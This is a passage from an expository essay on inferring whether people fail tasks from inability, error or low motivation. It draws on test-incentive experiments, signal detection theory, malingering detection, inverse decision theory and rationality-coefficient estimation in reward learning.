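Gneezy and colleagues also estimated how the same effort would change the American ranking. They matched each student's pattern of right and wrong answers with the PISA scores of real test-takers who had answered the same questions in the same way. By this estimate, the money raised scores by 22 to 24 PISA points, enough to move the United States from 36th place to about 19th, where Australia was.

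The researchers warn that the effect may not fully carry over to the real PISA, which uses nationally representative samples and a more carefully balanced set of questions. The American students in the experiment came from only two schools. The ranking calculation also raises the American score but leaves every other country's score unchanged. The experiment included no students from the countries between 19th and 36th place. If students there also hold back, paying everybody would move the United States up by fewer places. The estimate is better read as a measure of how many places effort could account for than as the country's true rank.

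Andreas Schleicher, who headed the OECD's education department, had a different objection. He joked to The Hechinger Report that its reporter should fly to Shanghai on United Airlines and return on China Eastern, to see the effect of staff motivation in another low-stakes setting. His point is reasonable, because people spend much of their lives on tasks that nobody offers them cash to do well. Predicting how they will do at those tasks requires knowing their performance, whereas deciding whether to reteach fractions requires knowing their competence.

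### Why a flat response is hard to interpret

Sally Sadoff, one of the researchers, told The Hechinger Report that they hypothesized that Shanghai students have a lot of intrinsic motivation and are used to trying hard on tests. If so, the money could do little to increase their effort. This is plausible, but the same scores could come from students who were able to do better and didn't think another 3.6 renminbi was worth the effort.

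A small model shows how that could happen. Suppose a student works until the burden of one more unit of effort exceeds its value to her. Each unit is worth m to her without pay, because she wants to do well, and the money adds p. When her effort is e, the burden of a further unit is e². She stops where e² = m + p, so her effort is √(m + p).

A student with m = 1 doesn't much care about the test, and a payment with p = 3 doubles her effort from 1 to 2. The same payment raises the effort of a student with m = 16 only from 4 to about 4.4. She could go further, since a payment with p = 9 would bring her to 5. The responses differ because the cost of each further unit of effort rises more and more steeply. If that cost were simply e, both students would add the same amount of effort. A small response therefore doesn't show that a student has reached her limit, and we must assume something about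 her costs to take it as a sign that she is already trying hard.

How a reward is offered also matters, sometimes more than its size. NBER's *Leveraging Behavioral Economics to Improve Educational Performance* summarises experiments in American schools in which delayed rewards did not improve scores. Older students responded to money only when they received it before the test and had to give it back if they didn't improve. Their scores then rose by 0.12 to 0.13 standard deviations. Younger students responded to trophies worth about three dollars. An experimenter who tried only delayed payment might have concluded that all these children were already doing their best.

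Ana's refusal is therefore informative only if she believes the offer, expects to be paid soon and cares about a hundred euros. The friend may know this, but a stranger running an experiment would have to assume it.

### Incentives and IQ scores

*Role of test motivation in intelligence testing* (Duckworth, Quinn and colleagues, 2011) is a meta-analysis of earlier studies, covering 46 samples and 2,008 people. It found that material rewards raised IQ scores by an average of 0.64 standard deviations, or nearly 10 points on the usual scale. This challenges psychologists' common assumption that intelligence tests measure the best a person can do. The effect seemed larger for people who started with lower scores. Penn Today's *What role does motivation play in IQ testing?* (2011) reports gains of about four points for people with above-average scores and almost fifteen for those below average.

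If those figures were right, a low IQ score would often reflect a lack of interest. Gneezy and colleagues found the opposite among their weakest students, who gained the least from being paid.

But the sources were poor. Gignac (2018) noted that only two of the 46 samples consisted of adults, and that incentives may help adults mainly on simple tests of speed. A more serious problem was a 1978 study by the child psychologist Stephen Breuning, which reported that record albums, portable radios and tickets to sporting events raised children's scores. In 1987 the American National Institute of Mental Health found that Breuning had fabricated results in ten articles it had funded. The 1978 study wasn't among them, and its journal didn't retract it until December 2024.

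Duckworth and two of her co-authors then reanalysed their data without it. Retraction Watch's *IQ study retracted in fallout from decades-old misconduct report* (2025) reports that the effect shrank but remained statistically significant. But all four of their tests now strongly suggested publication bias, the tendency of journals to favour studies that find an effect over those that don't. Once they adjusted for this bias, the effect was no longer significant, and they retracted the paper. The paper's other study, in which observers rated how motivated boys looked in videos of an IQ test, needed no correction. It shows that boys who looked more motivated tended to score higher, but a boy who finds the questions impossible may well look unmotivated.

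In 2022, Timothy Bates and Gilles Gignac published new experiments with adults. Across 3,007 people, reported effort and test scores were modestly correlated, at about 0.28. They then randomly assigned offers of money in three experiments with 1,201 people. None showed a statistically significant effect on scores, and larger payments had no more effect than smaller ones. The pooled effect was 0.166 standard deviations, or roughly 2.5 IQ points, which is about a quarter of Duckworth's estimate.

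That is small but probably not zero. If the 1,201 people were split evenly between paid and unpaid groups, the usual 95% interval would run from about 0.05 to 0.28, which excludes zero even though no single experiment did. It also excludes values near 0.64, at least for adults like these.

Later experiments by Bates included a separate check on motivation. According to PsyPost's *Trying harder on an intelligence test does not actually improve your score* (2026), people offered a reward said they were more willing to work hard on a second test of spatial reasoning, but they did no better on it. Their stated willingness is good evidence that the offer affected them, but people who are willing to work hard do not always do so.

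I don't think these results conflict with the American ones... 

The adults had volunteered for a study, whereas the American students were given a surprise test at school. Unpaid people may also have other reasons to try hard. In *What Is IQ*, on his blog Bet On It, the economist Bryan Caplan recalls once being surprised that IQ tests predict so much when nobody pays people to do well. His colleague Tyler Cowen answered that people try out of pride.

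### When the incentive lowers performance

Suppose the friend raises the offer until nobody could doubt that Ana wants the money. We can then safely assume that she is pursuing the goal, but we have more reason to doubt that the incentive leaves her ability unchanged.

In *Large Stakes and Big Mistakes* (2009), Ariely, Gneezy and colleagues tested whether very high pay can make people do worse. They ran experiments at MIT, the University of Chicago and in rural India, where a modest research budget could offer sums that were very large by local standards. People did various tasks and were paid according to how well they did, with rewards ranging from small to very large compared with their usual earnings. Very high rewards generally lowered performance, with what the paper calls "some important exceptions". At MIT, for example, higher pay helped students at a task that needed only fast key-pressing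 but hurt them at one that needed mental arithmetic.

The exception makes sense if high stakes increase effort but also disturb concentration, because pressing keys takes mostly effort. Climbing stairs is probably more like pressing keys than like arithmetic, unless the climber is afraid of falling.

Retraction Watch reports that a journal retracted another of Ariely's papers, on deadlines and procrastination, after outside investigators found signs of data tampering. The retraction doesn't concern *Large Stakes*, which had other co-authors, but it is a reason to want independent replications before relying on the size of the effect.

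If the effect is real, an experimenter can't make the argument safer just by paying more. Suppose someone solves a puzzle 3 times in 10 for no pay, 7 times in 10 for ten euros and 5 times in 10 for a year's salary. An experimenter who offered only the salary would estimate her competence at 0.5. Trying several amounts and using the highest success rate avoids this underestimate, since her success rate at any amount is a lower bound on her competence.

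The 0.5 figure is still useful for some purposes, because it measures how well she does when a year's salary depends on the puzzle. Similarly, a fire warden cares how well Ana climbs or descends when her life is at stake, even if she does it more gracefully when it isn't. The premise fails only when an observer applies a result from one level of stakes to another.

### Caplan and Alexander on mental illness

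Caplan's *The Economics of Szasz* (2006) applies the incentive argument to a much more contentious subject, mental illness. It builds on the work of Thomas Szasz, a psychiatrist who denied that mental illnesses are illnesses in the ordinary sense. Economists explain choices by preferences (what a person wants) and constraints (what limits her options). Caplan asks which of the two a psychiatric condition changes.

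Caplan proposes to tell the two apart by seeing whether incentives alone can change the behaviour. If an alcoholic stops drinking when somebody points a gun at him, then he was able to stay sober all along, and he drank because he preferred to. Caplan concludes that most mental illnesses are best understood as extreme preferences. For instance, he describes attention deficit hyperactivity disorder as a strong dislike of work combined with a taste for variety. If the gun changes nothing, he thinks the person very probably can't do what the gunman demands, but he doesn't treat this as certain.

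The psychiatrist Scott Alexander replied in *Contra Caplan on Mental Illness* (2015). One objection to Caplan's test is that it would also classify many physical illnesses as preferences. Someone with influenza stays in bed, but she could usually get up and go to work if threatened with a gun. By Caplan's test, her illness is therefore a strong preference for staying in bed. That description isn't exactly false, but it leaves out the fever, and a doctor who relied on it would treat her badly.

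Alexander also argues that a person may not endorse a strong desire. Many people with a mental illness say they hate what it makes them want and would gladly be rid of it. Caplan responds by citing social desirability bias, people's tendency to say whatever sounds good. A drinker who tells his family he longs to stop is telling them what they hope to hear, and Caplan gives more weight to what the drinker does.

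That warning is fair about what people say, but it applies less well to a drinker who pays for treatment or takes a drug that will make him sick if he drinks. These are actions, and they require him to give something up. His behaviour includes both the drinking and the efforts to prevent it, so an observer who trusts only behaviour still has to decide which shows what he wants.

How long the threat lasts also matters. Most people can hold their breath for half a minute at gunpoint, but nobody would infer that they can hold it for an hour. Similarly, if an alcoholic stays sober for an evening at gunpoint, that shows he can stay sober for an evening. It doesn't show whether he can stay sober for a year, which is a different goal g that nobody has tested with a year-long threat.

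Even where the test works, it doesn't establish that the condition is a preference. Suppose Ana's terror of stairs keeps her from climbing them unless more than 500 points are at stake. She stays in the lobby when offered a bet worth 100 points, but goes up when faced with a threat worth 10,000. Her response to the threat shows that a large enough incentive can overcome the terror, whereas no incentive would get her upstairs if her knees couldn't hold her. But it doesn't show whether the terror belongs to her reward or to her planner, since she would behave the same way in either case.

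The example also exposes a gap in the definition of competence. If the terror belongs to Ana's planner, whether she would climb depends on how many points R_g gives for reaching the top, which the definition sets at 1. Her competence is 0 with 1 point at stake and 0.9 with 10,000. For people like Ana, an observer should therefore state the stakes along with the probability. Caplan's gun measures competence at the highest possible stakes, but an alcoholic's family mostly wants to know what the alcoholic can do on an ordinary day.

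### What a response rules out

If Ana climbs the stairs for a hundred euros, inability is no longer a good explanation for her taking the lift, provided the money didn't give her strength she normally lacks. This doesn't show that she was unwilling before, because she may have wrongly believed the stairs were closed, and the money may have given her a reason to ask at the desk.

The friend can separate these by changing both what Ana knows and what she stands to gain. The table assumes that a hundred euros won't make her ask if she thinks the stairs are closed.

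| Why Ana takes the lift | Told that the stairs are open | Offered €100 | Told and offered €100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her knees would give way | Lift | Lift | Lift |
| She slightly prefers the lift | Lift | Stairs | Stairs |
| She believes the stairs are closed | Stairs | Lift | Stairs |
| She is terrified of stairs | Lift | Lift | Lift |

An observer who only offered money would group the mistaken Ana with the Ana whose knees would give way, and might arrange for somebody to carry her. Telling her about the stairs would have prevented this error and costs less than a hundred euros.

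The top and bottom rows are identical, and other explanations would give the same row. Ana may not care about a hundred euros, or may not believe that her friend will pay. She may even be failing on purpose so that her friend thinks she can't climb. A larger offer might get the terrified Ana to climb, though it might also frighten her more. A doctor could examine her knees without offering her anything.

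## Telling inability from error by the pattern of mistakes

A tally treats all of Ana's failures alike, but the way she fails may point to the cause. If she sets out for the stairs and doesn't arrive in time, it helps to know whether this happens every morning or one morning in ten, and whether it still happens after somebody has corrected her. (The predictions and calculations about Ana below are original, as are the other worked figures that no source is named for.)

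### Four kinds of mistake

Suppose Ana is trying every morning to reach the reading room by the stairs within ten minutes. She makes a *slip* if she has a sound plan and fails to carry it out, for example by walking past the stairwell door while talking on the phone. She has a *false belief* if she thinks the stairs are closed when they are open. A *systematic bias* is a tendency to err in one direction, such as always leaving too little time for the climb. A *lasting inability*, such as one caused by bad knees, stops her whatever she believes and however careful she is.

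| Kind of mistake | If she repeats the task | If somebody corrects her | If the task gets easier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slip | Fails now and then, at random | Slips about as often as before | Slips less, if there is less to get wrong |
| False belief | Fails the same way each time | Stops failing | Still fails, unless the belief no longer matters |
| Systematic bias | Errs in the same direction, by varying amounts | Improves, then drifts back | Fails less often but errs in the same direction |
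| Lasting inability | Fails nearly every time | Still fails | Succeeds once the task is easy enough |

A bias can look like a false belief until somebody corrects the belief. If Ana is told that the climb takes nine minutes, allows nine for a week and then goes back to allowing six, her mistake comes from a bias that keeps producing the wrong estimate.

The overall rate of failure can't separate these cases. Imagine two people who each pick the right one of two staircases in 80% of buildings. One makes a random mistake a fifth of the time, and the other has a false belief about one building in five. If both visit every building twice, the first person's two choices in the same building will differ 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 32% of the time, while the second person's will never differ. In *True-and-error models violate independence and yet they are testable*, Birnbaum (2013) makes a related criticism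 of preference tests that use only the proportion of times a person chose each option. Such tests can lead to wrong conclusions when repeated choices aren't independent.

All four rows of the table assume that Ana is trying. If she isn't, she can imitate any of them.

### Hearing a tone and saying so

A fire warden wants to know whether Ana would hear a faint alarm. He gives her a long series of trials, half with a faint tone and half silent, and after each one she says whether she heard anything. She says yes on half of the trials that have a tone. Her hearing may be poor, or she may hear fairly well but say yes only when she is sure.

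*Signal detection theory* separates these explanations by also using the silent trials. As *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage* explains, the theory assumes that each trial gives a person some amount of evidence. The evidence is greater on average when the tone is present, but perception is noisy, so some silent trials produce more evidence than some trials with a tone. The person says yes when the evidence exceeds a threshold, called the *criterion*.

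Let H be the hit rate, the proportion of tones to which Ana says yes, and F the false-alarm rate, the proportion of silences to which she says yes. The function z turns a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so that z(0.50) = 0 and z(0.046) = −1.68. Then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2.

The quantity d′ measures her ability to tell a tone from silence. It is the distance between the average evidence on trials with a tone and the average on trials without one. The criterion c measures her reluctance to say yes. It is 0 if she leans neither way and positive if she leans towards saying no.

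| Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.046 | 1.68 | 0.84 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.80 | 0.20 | 1.68 | 0 |

A hit rate of 0.50 could come from a cautious person with decent hearing (top row) or from someone who can't hear the tone at all (middle row). The person in the bottom row hears exactly as well as the cautious one but says yes more readily.

These formulas assume that the evidence is normally distributed with the same variance on both kinds of trial. They also fix its standard deviation at 1, which *The interpretation of behavior-model correlations in unidentified cognitive models* describes as essentially arbitrary. A d′ of 1.68 could therefore mean that the tone has a large effect on noisy evidence or a smaller effect on less noisy evidence.

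Equal variance often fails when people have to detect whether something is there. Miyoshi, Rahnev and Lau (2026), in *Correcting for unequal variance in signal detection models using response time*, illustrate the consequences. Suppose the tone raises the average evidence by only half a unit, but also makes the evidence 1.5 times as variable. A listener who says yes very readily will do so on 84% of tones and 84% of silences. Her d′ is 0, and she seems unable to hear the tone. If the same listener becomes stricter, she might say yes to 37% of tones and 16% of silences, which gives a d′ of 0.67. Her hearing hasn't changed. A better measure is

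d_a = μ / √[(1 + σ²) / 2],

where μ is the difference between the averages and σ is the ratio of the standard deviations. It is 0.39 for this listener however strict she is.

In eleven visual detection datasets covering 1,152 people, Miyoshi and colleagues found that σ averaged about 1.5. The ordinary d′ averaged 1.85, compared with 1.43 for d_a, and d′ tended to exaggerate ability most in people with strict criteria. *Dissociating sensitivity from bias in the Mini Profile of Music Perception Skills* checked the assumption listener by listener in a test of musical ability and found that it can hold for one person and fail for another.

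To estimate σ, the warden needs several pairs of hit and false-alarm rates from Ana, each at a different level of strictness. He could get them by changing how often the tone plays, or what she gains from a hit and loses from a false alarm. It takes less work to ask how confident she is in each answer, then calculate the rates counting only her confident yeses, then her fairly confident ones as well, and so on. Miyoshi and colleagues show that response times can replace confidence ratings if quicker answers mean stronger evidence. The two methods gave closely matching values of d_a, with an average correlation of 0.88 across people. If the evidence isn't normally distributed either, the warden can plot hits against false alarms at every level of strictness and measure the area under the curve, which doesn't require him to assume a shape for the distributions.

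These methods work only if Ana wants to do well. If she ignores the tones and answers by tossing a coin, her hit and false-alarm rates will both be 0.50 and her d′ will be 0, even if her hearing is perfect. The theory allows for reluctance to say yes, but it assumes she is using what she hears to give the right answer.

### Scoring worse than a guesser

People who claim compensation for a brain injury may gain from doing badly on a memory test. A *forced-choice test* offers two answers to each question, one of them right, and instructs people to guess when they don't know. Someone who remembers nothing will get about 25 out of 50 questions right, and the probability that they score 15 or lower is about 0.003. If a claimant scores 15, the more likely explanation is that she knows many of the answers and is avoiding them. For example, if she recognised the right answer to 20 questions, chose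 the other answer each time and guessed on the remaining 30, she would score 15 on average.

Failures usually reveal little about ability, but these failures contain information. Anyone who reversed her answers would get 35 right.

Scores far below chance don't show why an examinee chose the wrong answers. John misses the first floor whenever he wants to go there because his lift's buttons are wired the wrong way round, and he isn't pretending. An examinee who misunderstood the instructions and picked the picture she *hadn't* seen would also score far below chance while doing her best. Functional amnesia, in which people lose memories without brain damage that would account for it, is a harder case. Staniloiu and Markowitsch (2012), in *Towards Solving the Riddle of Forgetting in Functional Amnesia*, think that stress blocks retrieval. They add that these patients can still retrieve other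 kinds of memory, which may have led some clinicians to conclude wrongly that the patients were pretending. If a blocked memory can still influence a choice, a low score on a forced-choice test might not be deliberate.

Neuropsychologists therefore distinguish an invalid test result from *malingering*. The *American Academy of Clinical Neuropsychology (AACN) 2021 consensus statement on validity assessment* (Sweet, Heilbronner and colleagues, 2021) reserves "malingering" for people who deliberately exaggerate or invent a problem to gain something, such as money, or to avoid something, such as military service. No one can tell that purpose from a score without knowing something about the person's situation.

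### Most feigners don't score below chance

Researchers usually validate these tests by asking healthy people to fake an impairment. *Eliciting Response Bias Within Forced Choice Tests to Detect Random Responders* (Orthey, Vrij and colleagues, 2019) reviews studies in which below-chance scoring identified between 40% and 60% of the fakers and cleared about 95% of the people who performed honestly.

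Suppose a fifth of 1,000 claimants are faking and the test identifies half of them. It will flag 100 fakers and 40 of the 800 honest claimants, and it will miss the other 100 fakers. At these rates, a low score is fairly good evidence of faking, but a score near chance is only weak evidence of honesty.

Many fakers escape detection because they work out what the examiner is looking for. About 40% of participants report choosing wrong answers on purpose. Another 45–50% expect that this would give them away, so they mix right and wrong answers to seem to be guessing.

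People are bad at imitating chance, however. A real guesser switches between right and wrong answers about 50% of the time, whereas someone inventing a random sequence switches about 60% of the time. Orthey and colleagues tested whether this difference exposes fakers. They asked students to feign red-green blindness and, 100 times, pick the green square from a pair of squares, one red and one green. They kept only the 73 who said they had mixed their answers, and compared them with 10,000 simulated guessers. The number of correct answers didn't separate the groups in the standard version of the test. The number of switches separated them moderately well. Ranked by this measure, a faker was more suspicious than a guesser 69% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

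In another version the squares varied in how faint they were, which makes no difference to someone who can't tell the colours apart. But faintness had a statistically significant effect on the answers of 28% of the fakers, compared with 5% of the simulated guessers. Some fakers did better on the vivid squares and others did worse, evidently because they disagreed about what a colour-blind person would find difficult. The count of switches no longer worked reliably in this version, so adding one way to detect faking may make another less reliable.

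Orthey and colleagues describe an earlier case, from Hiscock and Hiscock, in which a patient's scores exposed him. He had to remember a five-digit number for five, ten or fifteen seconds and then pick it out of two. Even a five-year-old scored above chance at every delay. The patient scored at chance after five seconds and *below* chance after ten and fifteen, apparently because he thought longer delays should make the task harder for him. Greve, Binder and Bianchini (2009), in *Rates of below-chance performance in forced-choice symptom validity tests*, found something similar among 1,032 people they examined in a forensic practice. On two of the three tests, the sections that seemed harder produced more below-chance scores. Giving people several tests also produced more below-chance scores than giving them one.

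Examiners could instead relax the standard. Binder and Chafetz (2017), in *Determination of the smoking gun of intent*, argue for calling a score below chance if a guesser would score that low up to 20% of the time, instead of the usual 5%. On a 50-question test, this raises the cut-off from 18 correct answers to 21 and the share of real guessers who fail from about 3% to 16%.

### Scoring worse than patients do

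A more common approach uses a cut-off above chance. In the Test of Memory Malingering, people see 50 drawings and then pick each one out of a pair. According to *A Review of Approaches to Detecting Malingering in Forensic Contexts*, examiners become suspicious at a score of around 45, which is far better than guessing. Examiners can set the cut-off this high because the task is easier than it looks. The Institute of Medicine's *Psychological Testing in the Service of Disability Determination* (2015) notes that even people with severe brain injuries have done well on tests of this kind.

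Arithmetic is enough to show that a score of 15 is improbable for anyone who doesn't know the answers, but a score of 40 is suspicious only because patients who were trying usually did better. The examiner therefore has to assume that this claimant resembles those patients.

That assumption sometimes fails. Bigler, in a paper commissioned for the National Academies, discusses a study of 507 people with multiple sclerosis, in which 11% failed a test of this kind even though their diagnosis was not in doubt and none of them was suing anyone. Several passed when the examiners confronted them and let them try again, and their memory scores also improved. This shows that they had been able to do better, but not that they had been faking. The Institute of Medicine lists pain, fatigue, medication and psychiatric symptoms among the other reasons people give less than their best.

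It is also hard to find real fakers to check such tests on. *Assessment of feigned cognitive impairment in severe traumatic brain injury patients* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2016) used 40 healthy volunteers told to fake impairment, and 30 patients with severe brain injuries whose performance appeared invalid. Both groups did much worse than people who answered honestly. But the volunteers had far less at stake than a claimant does, and nobody knew for certain what the patients were able to do.

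### Answers that come too quickly

Response times can show low effort even when the score is unremarkable. If a question takes ten seconds to read and a student answers it in two, she can't have worked it out. Suppose she got 22 of 40 four-option questions right. She answered 16 of the 40 in under three seconds and got 4 of those right, as expected from guessing. She took her time on the other 24 and got 18 right. Her overall rate of 55% understates what she can do, and 75% is probably closer.

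It is closer only if the questions she rushed were no harder than the rest. She may have seen at a glance that she couldn't do them, in which case guessing quickly was sensible. Her speed shows that she didn't try those questions, but not whether trying would have helped. An experimenter could find out by giving her similar questions in shuffled order, or by paying her, as in the experiments on students' test scores. If her quick guesses cluster at the end of every version, boredom or fatigue is more likely than ignorance.

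A fast answer also means different things in different settings. Miyoshi and colleagues treat it as a sign of strong evidence in their detection tasks, because they assume that people are trying to answer correctly. On a tedious exam, it may mean that the student has stopped reading. The examiner has to decide which interpretation fits, since the response time can be the same in both cases. Someone who wants to appear slow can also wait before answering.

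### What mistakes reveal about preferences

Ana's criterion in the hearing test is evidence of what she wants. With a d′ of 1.68 and a c of 0.84, the evidence at her criterion is about 4.1 times as likely when there is a tone as when there is silence (e^(1.68 × 0.84)). Half the trials have a tone, so she says yes only when she is at least 80% sure. If she is choosing sensibly, she minds a false alarm about four times as much as a miss.

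Laidlaw and Russell (2021), in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, develop this kind of inference under the name of *inverse decision theory*. Their example is an emergency doctor who must decide whether to treat a patient for a heart attack. Let λ be the cost she assigns to treating someone who isn't having one, and 1 − λ the cost of failing to treat someone who is. (Laidlaw and Russell write c for λ, which would clash with the criterion.) If q is the probability of a heart attack given everything she has seen, her best rule is to treat when

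q ≥ λ.

An observer who knows q for each patient can look for the value of q at which she starts to treat. If she treats everyone above 30% and nobody below, λ is 0.3.

The borderline patients carry all the information. Nearly every doctor treats a patient who is certainly having a heart attack and sends home one who certainly isn't, whatever λ may be. Laidlaw and Russell prove that if every case is clear-cut, no method can reliably estimate λ, however many decisions it uses. If there is uncertainty, the observer can estimate λ to within ε, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, from

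m ≥ ln(2/δ) / (p ε)

decisions, where p measures how common cases close to the threshold are. If the probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, then p = 1, and 74 decisions are enough to get within 0.05 with 95% confidence. If borderline cases are a tenth as common, it takes 738.

This works even for some doctors who decide badly. Suppose a hurried doctor looks only at blood pressure and heart rate, which put a patient's chance of a heart attack at 30%. She ignores an electrocardiogram that raises the chance to 90%, and sends the patient home. An observer who assumes that she used all the data will conclude that λ is above 0.9 and that she is strongly averse to unnecessary treatment, while one who knows what she ignored will conclude only that λ is above 0.3. With that correction, Laidlaw and Russell's method needs no more decisions than before, provided that raising λ never makes her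 treat someone she would otherwise have sent home.

Often the observer doesn't know which data the doctor ignores. The observer can then consider a family of possibilities, such as every subset of the available measurements, and look for a subset and a λ that together reproduce her decisions. The number of decisions needed now grows with 1/ε² instead of 1/ε. The method also requires a technical condition, which is roughly that doctors who use different data must not agree with her at her actual value of λ while disagreeing at nearby values. Laidlaw and Russell give a case in which this condition fails and λ can't be identified.

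Laidlaw and Russell's result is consistent with Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem because it restricts the planner. The doctor may overlook data, but she must make the best use of the data she considers. Laidlaw and Russell show that λ can't be identified, even with unlimited data, under the weaker assumption that she does *almost* as well as the best possible doctor, though that assumption sounds more natural. They also assume that she prefers right decisions to wrong ones, which excludes the sign-reversed doctor who tries to harm her patients and fails. And the observer must know the true probabilities, which they admit is rare in practice. These assumptions are reasonable for doctors, but none of them comes from watching the doctor's decisions. Inferring false beliefs and preferences together needs similar assumptions.

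### When people know that someone is watching

The doctor's decisions reveal her preferences only if she is thinking about the patient, because a doctor who is thinking about the observer may treat everybody to avoid looking careless.

*The Empirical Implications of Privacy-Aware Choice* (Cummings, Echenique and Wierman, 2014) studies how much an observer can learn from the choices of someone who cares what they reveal. Alice is choosing one of three political blogs. She likes blog *a* best, but she knows that a company is monitoring her and that if she chooses *a*, it will infer that she prefers *a* to the others. She may therefore choose *b*. Cummings and colleagues assume that she always prefers to reveal less, and that she has a fixed ranking of the blogs, which she would follow if her choice didn't affect what the company learned. These two assumptions seem to limit what she might choose.

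They prove that every pattern of choices still fits every order of preference. Choosing *a* reveals that Alice prefers *a* to *b* and *c*, and choosing *b* reveals that she prefers *b* to *a* and *c*. Each choice reveals two comparisons, so assuming that she prefers to reveal less doesn't favour either. However much she likes the blog, she may dislike one revelation enough more than the other to outweigh that liking. Designing the menus cleverly doesn't help the company. Nor does it help if Alice realises that the company knows she cares about privacy, or if she goes any number of steps further in guessing what it thinks of her.

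In one of their examples, a shopper wants a simple camera because she couldn't operate a complicated one. Offered a simple, an intermediate and an advanced model, she buys the intermediate one to hide her lack of skill. An observer who ignored her embarrassment would overestimate both her taste for features and her skill. Someone who fakes a poor memory on a test is hiding an ability rather than an inability, but she too chooses her answers for what the examiner will infer from them.

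The result changes if the cost of being observed takes a particular form. In the *additive* model, Alice gets u(x) from choosing x and pays a separate penalty v(x, y) for revealing that she prefers x to each rejected option y. Her total is

u(x) − Σ v(x, y),

where the sum runs over the rejected options. Some patterns of choice are now impossible. Suppose Alice picks z over x when only those two are available, but picks x when y is added. The new option must have made z less attractive relative to x, so v(z, y) > v(x, y). If adding y also makes her switch from w to z, then v(w, y) > v(z, y), and if it makes her switch from x to w, then v(x, y) > v(w, y). These three inequalities form a circle, so no additive model fits all of her choices.

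An observer can therefore refute the additive model only by offering menus of different sizes. If every menu has n options, adding any amount k to u(x) and k/(n − 1) to each penalty v(x, y) leaves the total for x unchanged. Because k can differ between options, the same choices fit any order of preference. Suppose the library has only a lift and a staircase, and Ana takes the lift while her friend is watching. Her choice fits an additive model in which she prefers the stairs but would rather not be seen wanting to climb them.

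## Inferring motive and ability together

Laidlaw and Russell could work out what a doctor cares about because they allowed her only certain kinds of mistake. The same approach can help with competence. If an observer assumes that Ana's planner belongs to a known family, her behaviour under the reward she has becomes evidence about her behaviour under other rewards. How much the observer learns depends on the family. (The calculations about Ana, and other worked figures that no source is named for, are original.)

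### The noisy chooser

The most common family in machine learning has one unknown, the *rationality coefficient* β. A person who chooses between two options whose values to her differ by Δ picks the better one with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−βΔ)).

At β = 0 she tosses a coin, and the higher β is, the more reliably she picks what she prefers.

Suppose Ana now takes the stairs on 88% of mornings and the lift on the rest. Then βΔ must be 2. She may choose reliably but care only a little, with a β of 2 and the stairs worth 1 point more to her than the lift. Or she may choose erratically but care a lot, with a β of 0.5 and a difference of 4 points. Both accounts predict 88%, so watching her for longer won't show which is right.

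They imply different levels of competence. If her only goal were to take the stairs, and it was worth 1 point, she would take them 88% of the time with a β of 2 but only 62% with a β of 0.5. In general her competence is 1 / (1 + e^(−2/Δ)), which can be anything between 0.5 and 1, so the family rules out only the lower half of the range.

We can infer much more about Ana's preferences than about her competence. She prefers the stairs in every version of the account. If she also picks the passenger lift over the goods lift 73% of the time, the gap between stairs and lift is twice the gap between the two lifts, whatever β is. Only the overall size of the gaps is unknown. We can usually learn what Ana prefers without knowing that size, but we can't learn how competent she is, because β is undetermined too.

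As with Ana's terror of stairs, an estimate of competence has to include the stakes. If 1 point matters to her as much as a ten-euro bet, the two accounts predict different behavior when ten euros are at stake.

### Fixing the scale

Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed (2025), in *Blind Inverse Game Theory*, found this ambiguity in games where one player's gain is the other's loss. Their players choose noisily, with a "temperature" τ that corresponds to 1/β. A highly rational player in a low-stakes game looks the same as a highly irrational one in a high-stakes game, because choices depend only on the rewards divided by τ, and multiplying both by the same positive number leaves that ratio unchanged.

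Virk and colleagues remove the ambiguity by assuming that they know the overall size of the rewards. They measure this size as the magnitude of θ, a vector of reward weights with one weight for each feature of an outcome. They estimate θ/τ from the players' choices, then set τ so that θ has the assumed magnitude. They prove that this gives a unique answer if and only if the players don't choose all actions equally often and the features vary enough to separate the weights.

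If the assumed length is wrong, the relative weights are still estimated correctly, but τ is wrong by the same factor as the length. Virk and colleagues count this as robustness. In one simulation the true length was 5 and the true temperature 2, and the error in the relative weights stayed low even when the assumed length was ten times too large or too small. However, the error in τ distorts estimates of competence. A single chooser with a temperature of 2 has a β of 0.5, so her competence at a goal worth 1 on the true scale is 0.62. An observer who assumed a length of 1 would estimate her β as 2.5 and her competence as 0.92.

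Some researchers look for evidence about the size instead of assuming it. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) considers people who compare pairs of answers, with noise that can differ from answer to answer. Multiplying the rewards and the noise by the same factor leaves every comparison unchanged, so the paper adds "anchors", which are judgments of whether a single answer passes a fixed threshold. Two thresholds give two equations for an answer's two unknowns, its average value and its spread, and in a simulation two anchors were enough to recover both. The method requires the judges and the designer to understand the thresholds in the same way.

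In *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism*, Landolt, Maddux and colleagues (2025) give the example of a grid operator that wants to know how much trouble and discomfort it causes households to do their laundry or heating at other hours. A household's choices between schedules reveal only this burden multiplied by its β. To estimate β, they suggest in an appendix offering the household the same schedule at two different payments. The burden then cancels, and the household takes the higher payment with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−βΔp)), where Δp is the difference in money. A household that took an extra euro 73% of the time would have a β of 1 per euro.

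With β in these units, an observer could calculate a person's competence at any stake. If Ana's β is 0.2 per euro, her competence at choosing the stairs is 0.88 when ten euros depend on it.

But hardly anybody turns down an extra euro for the same laundry schedule 27% of the time. People make mistakes about schedules because it is hard to imagine how a week will go, and they don't have to do that when the two schedules are identical. The household would probably choose almost perfectly between the payments, so its measured β would be much too high for the choices the operator cares about. Landolt and colleagues outline the procedure without trying it on people.

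### Calibration with a known reward

When a person's reward is unknown, an experimenter can assign her one. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) first ask a person to act for a reward they assign. Only her rationality level, β, is then unknown, and they estimate it by finding the value that makes her choices most probable. They then use that β to infer the reward she actually has.

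They tested this on simulated people who moved around a grid of squares whose colours determined the reward. They calibrated β using five responses to each of four known rewards. When the simulated people were very erratic, the calibrated β gave much better estimates of the reward than the common default of 1, and about the same estimates as the true β.

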